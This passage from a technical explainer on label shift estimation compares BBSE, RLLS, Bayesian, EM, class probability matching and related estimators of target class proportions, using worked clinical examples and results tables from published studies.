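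If the soft matrix is not invertible either, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the classes that the classifier confuses. Merging loses the separate proportions of those classes but can still give good estimates for the others. Both kinds of matrix reduce many inputs to a few averages. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that this loss of information is why likelihood methods can be more efficient.

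### Pulling uncertain weights towards one

When data are scarce, ignoring the shift may be better than correcting for a badly estimated one. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, developed a compromise called RLLS. It estimates the shift $\theta = w - \mathbf{1}$, which is zero if no class has become more or less common:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \big\|\hat C\theta - (\hat\mu - \hat C\mathbf{1})\big\|_2 + \Delta\|\theta\|_2$$

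The vector $\hat C\mathbf{1}$ contains the predicted rates in the source, so the first term measures how well $\theta$ fits the change in those rates. The second term penalises large shifts. Its strength $\Delta$ should reflect the likely error in the confusion matrix, but in their experiments a hundredth of the theoretical value worked better. They recommend choosing $\Delta$ by cross-validation.

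RLLS then sets $\hat w = \mathbf{1} + \lambda\hat\theta$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 (ignore the shift) and 1 (use the estimate in full). If the estimated weights are 0.2 and 1.8, $\lambda = 0.5$ changes them to 0.6 and 1.4. The estimated prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, and an output of 0.80 becomes 0.63 instead of 0.31. If the original estimate was right, this change in the output is a large error, so $\lambda$ should be close to 1 when there are enough data.

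Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of $\hat\theta$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\|\theta\|\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

Unlike the BBSE bound, this bound requires no minimum number of source examples, and the number of classes no longer multiplies the target term. But $\sigma_{\min}$ is still in the denominator, so regularisation cannot recover a distinction that the classifier doesn't make.

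In one experiment on handwritten digits with 1,000 source examples, ignoring the shift gave the best accuracy with very few target inputs, an intermediate $\lambda$ was best for 10 to 500, and full weights were best above 1,000. With 10,000 images each from source and target and a large shift, RLLS reduced the error in the weights by up to a factor of ten compared with the baselines. The accuracies come from networks retrained on weighted examples, so they don't show directly how much RLLS would help posterior correction. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also warn that unweighted training sometimes beat both RLLS and BBSE. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for settings where label shift holds only approximately, uses RLLS as its default estimator of the target proportions.

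### Bayesian estimates

BBSE and RLLS each return a single set of weights without showing how far off it might be. A Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over the possible target proportions. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) points out that this helps when the classifier has fewer possible predictions than there are classes, because the predictions then cannot determine all the proportions and the distribution stays wide however much data arrives.

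With many classes, there may be too few labelled examples to estimate the confusion matrix well. If 5,000 examples are spread evenly over 100 classes, each column's 100 entries must be estimated from only 50 examples. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses this by sharing information between similar classes. The method models the prediction counts in both the source and target data, and estimates $q(y)$ together with the conditional confusion matrix $p(\hat y|y)$.

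A graph connects similar classes, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between classes $i$ and $j$. In the image experiments, it comes from a language model's representations of the class names, or for digits from the classifier's own features. If $\theta_i$ now stands for $\log q(i)$ minus the average over classes, the prior distribution makes large differences between connected classes less likely by adding a penalty to the negative log-likelihood:

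$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)^2$$

Each column of the confusion matrix gets a similar penalty. If the classifier sometimes mistakes a bus for a car, the model predicts that it will also mistake a bus for a lorry. The data help determine the strength $\tau$ of each penalty.

Kimura proves that the estimates concentrate around the true values at a rate of $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the total number of source and target examples. The target sample has to grow too, because source data alone contain no information about $q(y)$. The variance of each estimated proportion is at most a constant divided by $N\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the graph is. The bias from a wrong graph shrinks as $1/N$. The graph should therefore matter most in small samples, where a wrong one could also do the most harm.

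Kimura tested the method with 10,000 training images, 5,000 labelled images for the confusion matrix and 10,000 unlabelled target images. The error below is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true proportions.

| Method | Error, MNIST (10 classes) | Error, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Error, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Corrected accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 | 69.0% |
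| RLLS | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 71.2% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.71 | 73.4% |
| Graph-smoothed Bayesian | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 | 78.3% |

These are large improvements, but at least one baseline result looks wrong. The comparison includes an EM algorithm whose error on CIFAR-100 is 2.10. EM should always return valid proportions, and two sets of proportions that each sum to one can differ by at most 2. The target proportions on CIFAR also fell as the class number rose, so it is unclear how much the similarity graph helped estimate the proportions rather than the confusion matrix. The main comparison doesn't test how often the method's uncertainty intervals contain the true proportions, which a user would need to know before relying on them.

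### Confidence regions that hold in finite samples

*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) constructs a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability, for any sample size. The method assumes label shift but does not require a prior distribution or a calibrated classifier.

They begin with a confidence interval for each entry of the joint confusion matrix and each predicted rate in the target. With $k$ classes there are $k^2 + k$ intervals. If each misses its true value with probability at most $\delta/(k^2+k)$, all of them are right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Writing lower and upper limits with bars below and above, the region is

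$$\Omega = \{w \ge 0 : \ \overline{C}w \ge \underline{\mu}, \ \ \underline{C}w \le \overline{\mu}\}$$

Because weights cannot be negative, each predicted rate must lie between the values given by the lowest and highest possible matrix entries. A set of weights is possible if, for every prediction, this range overlaps the interval for the observed rate. Li and colleagues prove that $\Omega$ contains exactly the non-negative weights that are compatible with the intervals. The constraints are linear, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible weight for each class.

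In the example with an estimated prevalence of 10%, if each matrix entry and predicted rate could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the weight of the ill lies between 0.029 and 0.371, and the prevalence between 1.4% and 18.6%. The corrected probability for the patient with an output of 0.80 could then be anywhere from 5% to 48%, even if that output is exactly right for the source.

An earlier method, from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023), solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, using intervals in place of numbers. In this example, it gives a prevalence between 0.6% and 18.9%. The range is wider because elimination uses the same matrix entry several times and may take its upper limit in one step and its lower limit in another, a combination that no single matrix could produce.

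On simulated data, Li and colleagues found that the elimination intervals were typically 1.2 times as long as the linear programming intervals with two classes, and about 1,900 times as long with 200 or more. Linear programming also gave shorter intervals on all four of their text and image benchmarks. It was slower, taking 1.7 seconds for 500 classes compared with 0.26 seconds for elimination.

The new region can still be wider than necessary because it doesn't use the fact that the matrix entries sum to one, or that the counts depend on each other. Using this information could shrink the region, but linear programming might then not be enough to compute it. The method also needs many intervals. With 100 classes there are 10,100, so each must be very wide for all of them to hold at once.

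Li and colleagues used the regions to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true class at least 90% of the time. Each list must be long enough to meet that target for every set of weights in the region. On a news dataset, lists based on BBSE's single estimate fell short of 90% under the most extreme shifts, while lists based on the regions did not.

A simulation with five classes shows that the guarantee depends on label shift. In the second half of the table, the inputs within each class are more spread out in the target than in the source, so $p(x|y)$ has changed.

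| How often the list contains the true class | 50 examples | 5,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds, BBSE weights | 89.7% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Label shift holds, linear-programming intervals | 93.9% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Label shift fails, true class weights | 87.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Label shift fails, BBSE weights | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Label shift fails, linear-programming intervals | 91.7% | 90.1% | 87.7% |

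With few examples, the intervals are wide enough to keep coverage at 90% or above despite the violation. As the sample grows, the intervals narrow and coverage falls below 90%. A user who tested the method on a small sample could therefore conclude that it works, then see it fail after collecting more data.

Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem in street images, using Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers made up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, so their weight was about 26. Even with the true weights, the lists contained the right class less than 90% of the time, which suggests that objects of the same class looked different in the two cities. The confidence regions kept coverage above 90% at the sample sizes tested, but the label shift assumption probably didn't hold, so coverage isn't guaranteed to stay there with more data.

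## Estimating the class weights from the predicted probabilities

A hard confusion matrix treats a patient with an output of 0.51 the same as one with an output of 0.99, because the classifier labels both as ill. Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the outputs themselves to find the class weights that make the unlabelled target inputs most probable. The outputs need to be calibrated for this method, but not for BBSE, which measures the classifier's errors on labelled data.

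### The likelihood of the target inputs

Under label shift, the denominator in posterior correction equals $q(x)/p(x)$. Multiplying it by $p(x_i)$ gives the density of a target input $x_i$, with $j$ running over the classes:

$$q(x_i) = p(x_i)\sum_j w(j)\,p(j|x_i)$$

For $m$ independent inputs, the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \log p(x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^m \log\sum_j w(j)\,p(j|x_i)$$

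The first sum doesn't depend on the weights, so there is no need to estimate the density of an image or a set of symptoms. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, derive the same likelihood in terms of the target priors. With the classifier's outputs in place of the true posteriors, the estimator maximises

$$\ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^m \log\sum_j w(j)\,\hat p(j|x_i)$$

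over all non-negative weights with $\sum_j \hat p(j)\,w(j) = 1$. This last condition makes the estimated target priors sum to one.

Any local maximum of $\ell$ is also a global maximum, because $\ell$ is concave and the allowed weights form a convex set. The sum inside each logarithm is linear in the weights, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Convexity of the set means that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. Along the line from a lower point to a higher one, a concave function rises from the start, so the lower point cannot be a local maximum. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues warned that a search might stop at a local maximum that was not global, although this never happened in their simulations. Saerens and Decaestecker credit du Plessis and colleagues and Alexandari and colleagues with showing that $\ell$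 has no such maxima.

The maximum may still be flat. If a two-class classifier outputs the source prior for every input, all weights fit equally well.

### The EM algorithm

There is no formula for the maximum, so Saerens and colleagues find it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. They needed it to assign each pixel in satellite images to one of 11 types of land cover. The proportions of forest, farmland and roads differed from map to map, and nobody had measured them in advance.

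If the classes of the target inputs were known, the best estimate of each prior would be the share of inputs in that class. EM uses probabilities instead of the unknown classes. It starts from the source priors and repeats two steps:

1. Apply posterior correction to every target input, using the current estimate of the priors:

$$\hat q^{(s)}(y|x_i) = \frac{\hat q^{(s)}(y)\,\hat p(y|x_i)/\hat p(y)}{\sum_j \hat q^{(s)}(j)\,\hat p(j|x_i)/\hat p(j)}$$

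2. Average the corrected posteriors to get the next estimate:

$$\hat q^{(s+1)}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat q^{(s)}(y|x_i)$$

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. To see why, write $r_i(y)$ for the corrected posteriors from step 1. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of each input:

$$\log\sum_y q(y)\,p(x_i|y) \ \ge\ \sum_y r_i(y)\log\frac{q(y)\,p(x_i|y)}{r_i(y)}$$

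The two sides are equal at the current priors. The average in step 2 maximises the sum of these bounds over all inputs, so the likelihood is at least as high at the new priors as at the old ones.

Suppose that half of the source examples are ill and that the classifier outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for four target patients.

| Round | Estimated prior | Patient with 0.9 | Patients with 0.2 | Patient with 0.1 |
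|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The first average, 0.35, is too high because the original probabilities are based on a prior of 0.5 for illness. Correcting them for a prior of 0.35 lowers them, which lowers the next average. The estimate stops changing at 0.22, where the average of the corrected probabilities equals the prior used to correct them. The class weights are then 0.44 for the ill and 1.56 for the healthy.

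In this example, each late round removes about half of the remaining error. EM is slower when the classes overlap more. In the invented clinic, where the classifier uses a single symptom and the true prevalence is 2%, the estimate goes from 50% to 26%, then 15%, then 10%, and near the end each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Stopping after a few rounds would leave the estimate far too close to the source prior. Gradient ascent is an alternative, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) reports that EM converged faster in earlier experiments and gave similar results.

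Saerens and Decaestecker warn that EM can get stuck assigning every input to one class. If the estimated prior of a class is zero, its corrected probabilities are also zero, and so is their average, which becomes the next estimate of the prior. Starting from the source priors avoids this problem because they are all positive.

However, the true maximum of the likelihood can also be at zero. If the first patient's output had been 0.7 instead of 0.9, the four outputs would be most probable in a population with no disease. With equal source priors, this happens whenever the average odds of disease across the target inputs are 1 or less, and here the average would be 0.74. EM would then shrink the prior round by round, and the patient with an output of 0.7 would end up with almost no estimated risk. Four patients are far too few to justify that conclusion. Unlike BBSE, maximum likelihood never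 gives negative weights, but it can still rule out a class on weak evidence.

### How well EM recovered known proportions

Saerens and colleagues tested EM with the small network they trained on equal numbers of artificial examples from two classes. The dataset, Ringnorm, has 20 numerical features, and each class follows a normal distribution with its own covariance. They used nine test sets of 1,000 cases, in which the first class made up 10% to 90% of the cases, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. EM converged in at most five rounds.

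| True prior | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy with EM priors | Accuracy with confusion-matrix priors | Accuracy with true priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
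| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

When the true prior was 10%, EM's estimate was off by nearly half that value. Correcting with the estimate still gave most of the possible gain in accuracy, because few cases had outputs between the threshold it implied and the correct one. The error would affect the corrected probabilities more than the decisions.

The comparison is unfair to the confusion-matrix method because Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix on the network's own training data. A network that fits those data almost perfectly appears to make no mistakes, so the method has nothing to correct and returns roughly the share of cases the network assigns to the class. If the network classifies 90% of each class correctly on new data, it assigns 18% of cases to a class whose true prior is 10%, almost exactly the estimate in the table. A matrix computed from held-out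 data might have given much better estimates.

EM's estimates are also biased towards 50%, but less so. Overconfident outputs would explain this, because if every output were 0 or 1, posterior correction would change nothing and EM would just count predictions.

In a second experiment, the true prior was 20% and the training set shrank from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between the network's outputs and the true posteriors rose from about 0.11 to 0.20, while EM's estimate of the prior rose only from 22.0% to 24.9%. Reducing the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 had little effect.

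In tests on three medical datasets, the networks had only 50 training cases per class, and 20% of the test cases belonged to the first class. EM estimated this share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. Correction with these estimates raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but both results were below the 80% that assigning every case to the larger class would have achieved. Even correction with the true priors reached only 78.3% and 79.1%, so the networks' probabilities must have been poor.

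### Testing whether the proportions changed

The likelihood also provides a test for label shift. If no class has become more or less common, every weight is 1, the sum inside each logarithm is 1, and $\ell$ is zero. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the estimated weights is therefore

$$2\sum_{i=1}^m \log\sum_j \hat w(j)\,\hat p(j|x_i)$$

Saerens and colleagues compare this number with a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of classes. For the four patients it is 0.71, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level with two classes. In such a small sample, chance could easily produce even a fall in prevalence from 50% to 22%. With 24 patients in the same pattern, the statistic would be 4.3, and the change would be significant.

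On Ringnorm, the test was significant at the 1% level in all ten repetitions for every true prior except 50%, where it was never significant. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting the outputs only after a significant result, but such a result doesn't guarantee that correction will improve decisions. At a true prior of 40%, the test detected the shift every time, but accuracy was 90.4% both before and after correction with EM.

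The chi-squared threshold assumes that the outputs are the true source posteriors. If they are systematically too high for one class, a large enough sample will produce a significant result even when the class priors have not changed. A simple check is to run the test on held-out source data, where the result should not be significant.

### Class probability matching

Wen and colleagues estimate the weights with a different method, which they call class probability matching. They weight the target inputs to resemble the source, instead of adjusting the source to resemble the target. The source posterior, averaged over these weighted inputs, should then equal the source prior, which is easy to measure.

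The derivation starts from $p(y) = \int p(y|x)\,p(x)\,dx$. An average over target inputs can replace this integral if each input has the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Under label shift, that ratio is $1/\sum_j w(j)\,p(j|x)$, so

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(y|x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p(j|x)}\right] \quad \text{for every class } y$$

This is a system of $k$ equations in $k$ unknown weights. Wen and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the target inputs and minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides.

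The weights that EM found satisfy these equations for the four patients. The denominators are 0.55, 1.34, 1.34 and 1.45. Dividing the predicted probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 by these denominators and averaging the results gives 0.50, the source prior.

This agreement is no coincidence. To maximise $\ell(w)/m$ subject to $\sum_j \hat p(j)\,w(j) = 1$, we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $w(y)$ to zero:

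$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\hat p(y|x_i)}{\sum_j w(j)\,\hat p(j|x_i)} = \lambda\,\hat p(y)$$

Multiplying both sides by $w(y)$ and summing over the classes gives 1 on the left and $\lambda$ on the right, so $\lambda = 1$ and the condition is the matching equation. Because $\ell$ is concave, any positive weights that solve the matching equations also maximise the likelihood. EM stops at the same point. Each round multiplies a class's estimated prior by the left side of the matching equation divided by $\hat p(y)$, so a positive prior stops changing when the two are equal.

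The methods can give different estimates when the likelihood is highest with some weights at zero. For those classes, the left side may be smaller than $\hat p(y)$. There may then be no non-negative weights that solve all the matching equations, and minimising the squared differences spreads the mismatch over all classes, including those with positive weights.

Wen, Betken and Hang (2024) prove in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation* that the exact equations have a unique solution if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent. BBSE has a stronger requirement, an invertible confusion matrix. In the four-class example where the predictions cannot separate two targets, the predicted probabilities might still separate them.

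The paper on class probability matching also argues that its method avoids the prediction errors that affect BBSE. This is doubtful, because BBSE allows for those errors, while class probability matching, like EM, assumes that the classifier's predicted probabilities are correct.

### Comparisons on real data

Wen and colleagues compared the estimators on four datasets. They used equal class proportions in the source, removed some classes from the target and drew the proportions of the rest from a Dirichlet distribution. Small values of its parameter $\alpha$ concentrate the examples in a few classes. All methods used the same kernel logistic regression, and each result is an average over 100 repetitions. The table shows the mean squared errors of the estimated target priors for $\alpha = 1$, the most uneven setting, in the unit given for each dataset.

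| Dataset (classes in source, in target) | BBSE error | RLLS error | Maximum-likelihood error | Matching error | Accuracy, maximum likelihood | Accuracy, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dionis (355, 100), 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Volkert (10, 4), 10⁻⁴ | 10.3 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Covertype (7, 5), 10⁻⁴ | 11.3 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
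| Gas Sensor (6, 4), 10⁻⁴ | 91.6 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Matching had the lowest error on three of the datasets, but maximum likelihood beat it on Covertype at every value of $\alpha$. Even on Dionis, matching improved accuracy over maximum likelihood by at most 0.7 percentage points. BBSE and RLLS also estimated the priors on Dionis better than maximum likelihood did. Accuracy on Dionis improved as the number of target inputs rose from 880 to 3,550, then stayed about the same up to 14,420.

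The Gas Sensor errors look too large. Counting the predictions of a classifier that is right 96% of the time should estimate the class proportions with an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at most, but every estimator in the table has a far larger error. Perhaps the samples did not have the intended proportions.

In the 2024 study's experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-100, the target contained only ten of the 100 classes. With calibrated outputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the median squared error of the weights was 1.70 for BBSE, 1.12 for RLLS, 0.23 for EM and 0.11 for matching. Accuracy was 94.6% with EM and 95.5% with matching. At $\alpha = 10$, where the ten classes were nearly balanced, the error was 0.153 for EM and 0.144 for matching.

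Since matching and maximum likelihood have the same solution when all weights are positive, these gains don't show that matching is a better principle. The targets in the CIFAR-100 experiments and in the table above all lacked some source classes, so zero weights could account for a difference. The stopping rule and the estimate of the source priors could also contribute.

Sipka and colleagues found that neither EM nor a well-designed confusion-matrix method was clearly better. They replaced BBSE's matrix inversion with a likelihood for the number of times the classifier predicts each class, and allowed only valid proportions, so estimates can't be negative and the matrix doesn't have to be invertible. With a soft confusion matrix, their method gave better accuracy than EM in seven of ten settings on three image datasets, with and without calibration. EM did slightly better when there were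 few target inputs.

They therefore chose EM for a practical test with a classifier for 10,000 plant species and only 2,072 test images. Calibration and correction with EM's priors raised accuracy from 37.95% to 41.35%. With about five times as many species as images, EM cannot have estimated each species' proportion well, but identifying groups of common and rare species may have been enough to improve accuracy.

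### Adding a prior over the class proportions

A Bayesian version of EM can keep small samples from producing extreme weights. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, use a Dirichlet distribution to describe which target proportions are plausible before seeing the data. With the same parameter $\alpha > 1$ for every class, it favours equal proportions. The only change to the algorithm is in the averaging step:

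$$\hat q^{(s+1)}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m \hat q^{(s)}(y|x_i) + \alpha - 1}{m + k(\alpha - 1)}$$

This is the same as adding $\alpha - 1$ imaginary examples to each class. With $\alpha = 2$, the estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.36 for the four patients but stays at 0.22 for 400 patients in the same pattern. No class can receive a prior of zero. Ye and colleagues prove that the maximum is unique and that EM converges to it.

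The result depends on $\alpha$, which the user must choose. Ye and colleagues set it with a rule of thumb that strengthens the pull towards equal proportions when the source classes are very unbalanced or the estimated shift is large. They also tried drawing 5,000 samples from the posterior distribution of the proportions, correcting the classifier with each and averaging the results.

They tested both versions on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs. In the first and last columns below, the most common target class has 25 times as many images as the rarest.

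| Accuracy on ImageNet-LT | Same classes common as in training | All classes equally common | Order of classes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.6% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| BBSE, soft matrix | 61.0% | 48.2% | 37.9% |
| Maximum likelihood | 59.1% | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| Dirichlet prior | 60.7% | 50.3% | 41.3% |
| Dirichlet prior, averaged over samples | 60.8% | 50.3% | 41.3% |

The Dirichlet prior improved on plain maximum likelihood in all three columns, even when the true proportions were far from equal. Averaging over samples added almost nothing to accuracy, though the samples can be used to measure uncertainty in the proportions. When the target resembled the training data, every correction in the table made accuracy worse, because errors in the estimated weights did more harm than the shift itself.

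In the CIFAR-100 experiments, including those with unbalanced training data, the method had a smaller advantage, estimating the weights better than its competitors in only 50% to 55% of settings.

Sipka and colleagues show that a fixed prior can make the correction less accurate. They used $\alpha = 3$ for all classes, with a different optimiser. On the Places365 scene dataset, they trained a network on balanced data and tested it on a long-tailed target. Accuracy was 58.2% without correction, 82.6% with EM and 77.0% with the Dirichlet prior. When the target was balanced, matching the prior, using the prior improved on EM in only two of six comparisons, by at most 0.5 percentage points. In two others, accuracy varied so much between runs that the optimiser may sometimes have failed. On balanced targets, the same prior helped their confusion-matrix method more, raising accuracy on ImageNet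 from 35.9% to 36.6%.

### Updating the estimate one input at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace EM's repeated averages with a count that starts from the easiest inputs. Their method has three stages:

1. Accept the predicted classes of the most confident target inputs, and use their proportions as a first estimate. The share of inputs accepted at this stage equals the classifier's recall on its worst class, where recall is the share of a class that it identifies correctly.
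2. Go through the other inputs from most to least confident. Correct each one with the current estimate, add its most probable class to the count, and update the estimate.
3. Correct all inputs with the resulting estimate, and count the most probable classes once more.

The method only has to identify the most probable class after correction, so the individual probabilities need not be accurate. But counting the most probable classes gives biased estimates of the proportions when the classes overlap. In the invented clinic, 11.4% of visitors have the symptom and 2% are ill. The method would begin by counting everyone with the symptom as ill, which gives an estimated prevalence of 11.4%. At that prevalence, their corrected probability of being ill is 0.507, so they would still be counted as ill. The final estimate would be 11.4% however many people visited, whereas EM's estimate would approach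 2% as the number of visitors grew.

Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier that is confident about most inputs, which suits their two image datasets. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths, for very uneven target proportions ($\alpha = 0.1$).

| Dataset and outputs | RLLS | EM | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncalibrated | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
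| CIFAR-10, calibrated | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| MNIST, uncalibrated | 2.62 | 2.99 | 3.14 |
| MNIST, calibrated | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The calibrated rows use a calibration method that also adjusts the balance between classes. With this calibration, the incremental update had the lowest error of the three methods on both datasets at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 1 and 10. Without calibration, RLLS was often better than the other two.

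Better weights did little to improve classification. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly at $\alpha = 0.1$ and made no significant difference for milder shifts. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it also significantly lowered the average recall across classes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective. But average recall should fall when some classes become very rare, because posterior correction moves doubtful inputs into the common classes. Logit adjustment is better suited to users who care equally about every class.

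## Measuring how wrong the predicted probabilities are

Posterior correction multiplies whatever probabilities the classifier outputs, so it needs more from a classifier than a high accuracy. Suppose that patients with certain symptoms have a 70% chance of being ill in the source. One classifier gives them 60% and another 99%. Both label them as ill, which is right 70% of the time, the best any classifier can do for these patients. Now suppose that half of the source examples are ill but only 20% of the target patients are. The correction divides the odds of illness by four:

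| | Probability of illness in the source | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| First classifier | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Second classifier | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the target, these patients are more likely to be healthy. After the correction, the first classifier's probabilities reflect this, but the second classifier assigns them a probability of illness close to 1. Accuracy in the source depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.50. The corrected prediction depends on whether the source probability is above 0.80, which accuracy doesn't measure.

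### Excess risk as a divergence

Excess cross-entropy risk does measure how far the probabilities are from the truth. For an input $x$, a classifier's expected log loss is $-\sum_y p(y|x)\log\hat p(y|x)$. If it output the true posterior, the loss would be $-\sum_y p(y|x)\log p(y|x)$, the lowest possible. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over the source inputs gives the excess risk:

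$$R(\hat p) - R^* = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\hat p(y|x)}\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the true posterior to the estimated one, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergences for the two classifiers are

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.02, \qquad 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.99} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 0.78$$

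The large value comes from the healthy patients. They make up 30% of the group, but the second classifier put the probability of being healthy at only 1%. Because the true probabilities weight the logarithms, the divergence is largest when a classifier nearly rules out something that happens fairly often. The reverse mistake, estimating 0.70 when the truth is 0.99, gives a smaller divergence of 0.31.

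The exponential of the negative divergence is easier to interpret. It is 0.98 for the first classifier and 0.46 for the second, so the probability the second classifier gives to the class that occurs is, on a geometric average, less than half its true posterior probability.

Excess risk is hard to estimate directly from labelled data because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. The first classifier's log loss of 0.63 is very good for these patients, since even the true posterior has a loss of 0.61. If the symptoms determined the disease exactly, the lowest possible loss would be zero and 0.63 would be very poor. But the minimum is the same for every classifier, so the difference between two classifiers' log losses on the same held-out data estimates the difference between their excess risks.

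### What excess risk implies about accuracy

A low excess risk guarantees good accuracy. The excess classification error is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. Wen and colleagues use a standard inequality that relates it to the excess cross-entropy risk:

$$R_{\text{class}}(\hat p) - R^*_{\text{class}} \le 2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{R(\hat p) - R^*}$$

A short proof gives an even smaller constant. Suppose that $a$ is the most probable class for an input, but the classifier chooses $b$. The excess error for this input is $p(a|x) - p(b|x)$. Since the classifier chose $b$, we know that $\hat p(b|x) \ge \hat p(a|x)$, and therefore

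$$p(a|x) - p(b|x) \le \big[p(a|x) - \hat p(a|x)\big] + \big[\hat p(b|x) - p(b|x)\big] \le \sum_y |p(y|x) - \hat p(y|x)|$$

This last sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}$ by Pinsker's inequality. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so averaging over inputs gives the inequality with $\sqrt2$ in place of $2\sqrt2$.

Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, use this sharper form and credit it to work from 2004 and 2006. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, also obtain the constant $\sqrt2$, with extra terms if the model family doesn't contain the true posterior. They show that the bound can't be improved much. If the true probability of illness is 0.70 and the classifier outputs just under 0.50, it chooses the wrong class, and its excess error is 0.40. Its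 excess risk is 0.082, so the sharper inequality gives an upper bound of 0.406 on the excess error.

Because of the square root, the excess risk must be below 0.00005 to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible. Abramovich and Grinshtein get better bounds for logistic regression when the true probabilities stay away from one half, because a classifier can then choose the wrong class only if its predicted probability is fairly far from the true one. If no true probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the excess error is at most five times the excess risk, so an excess risk of 0.002 is enough for the same guarantee. For posterior correction, though, the true probabilities must stay away from the new threshold, such as 0.80 in the opening example.

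The converse of the inequality fails, because a bound on the classification error does not bound the excess risk. The classifier that outputs 0.99 has no excess classification error but an excess risk of 0.78. If it output 0.999999 instead, its accuracy would be the same but its excess risk would be 3.5. The excess risk grows without limit as the output approaches 1.

### Calibration and grouping

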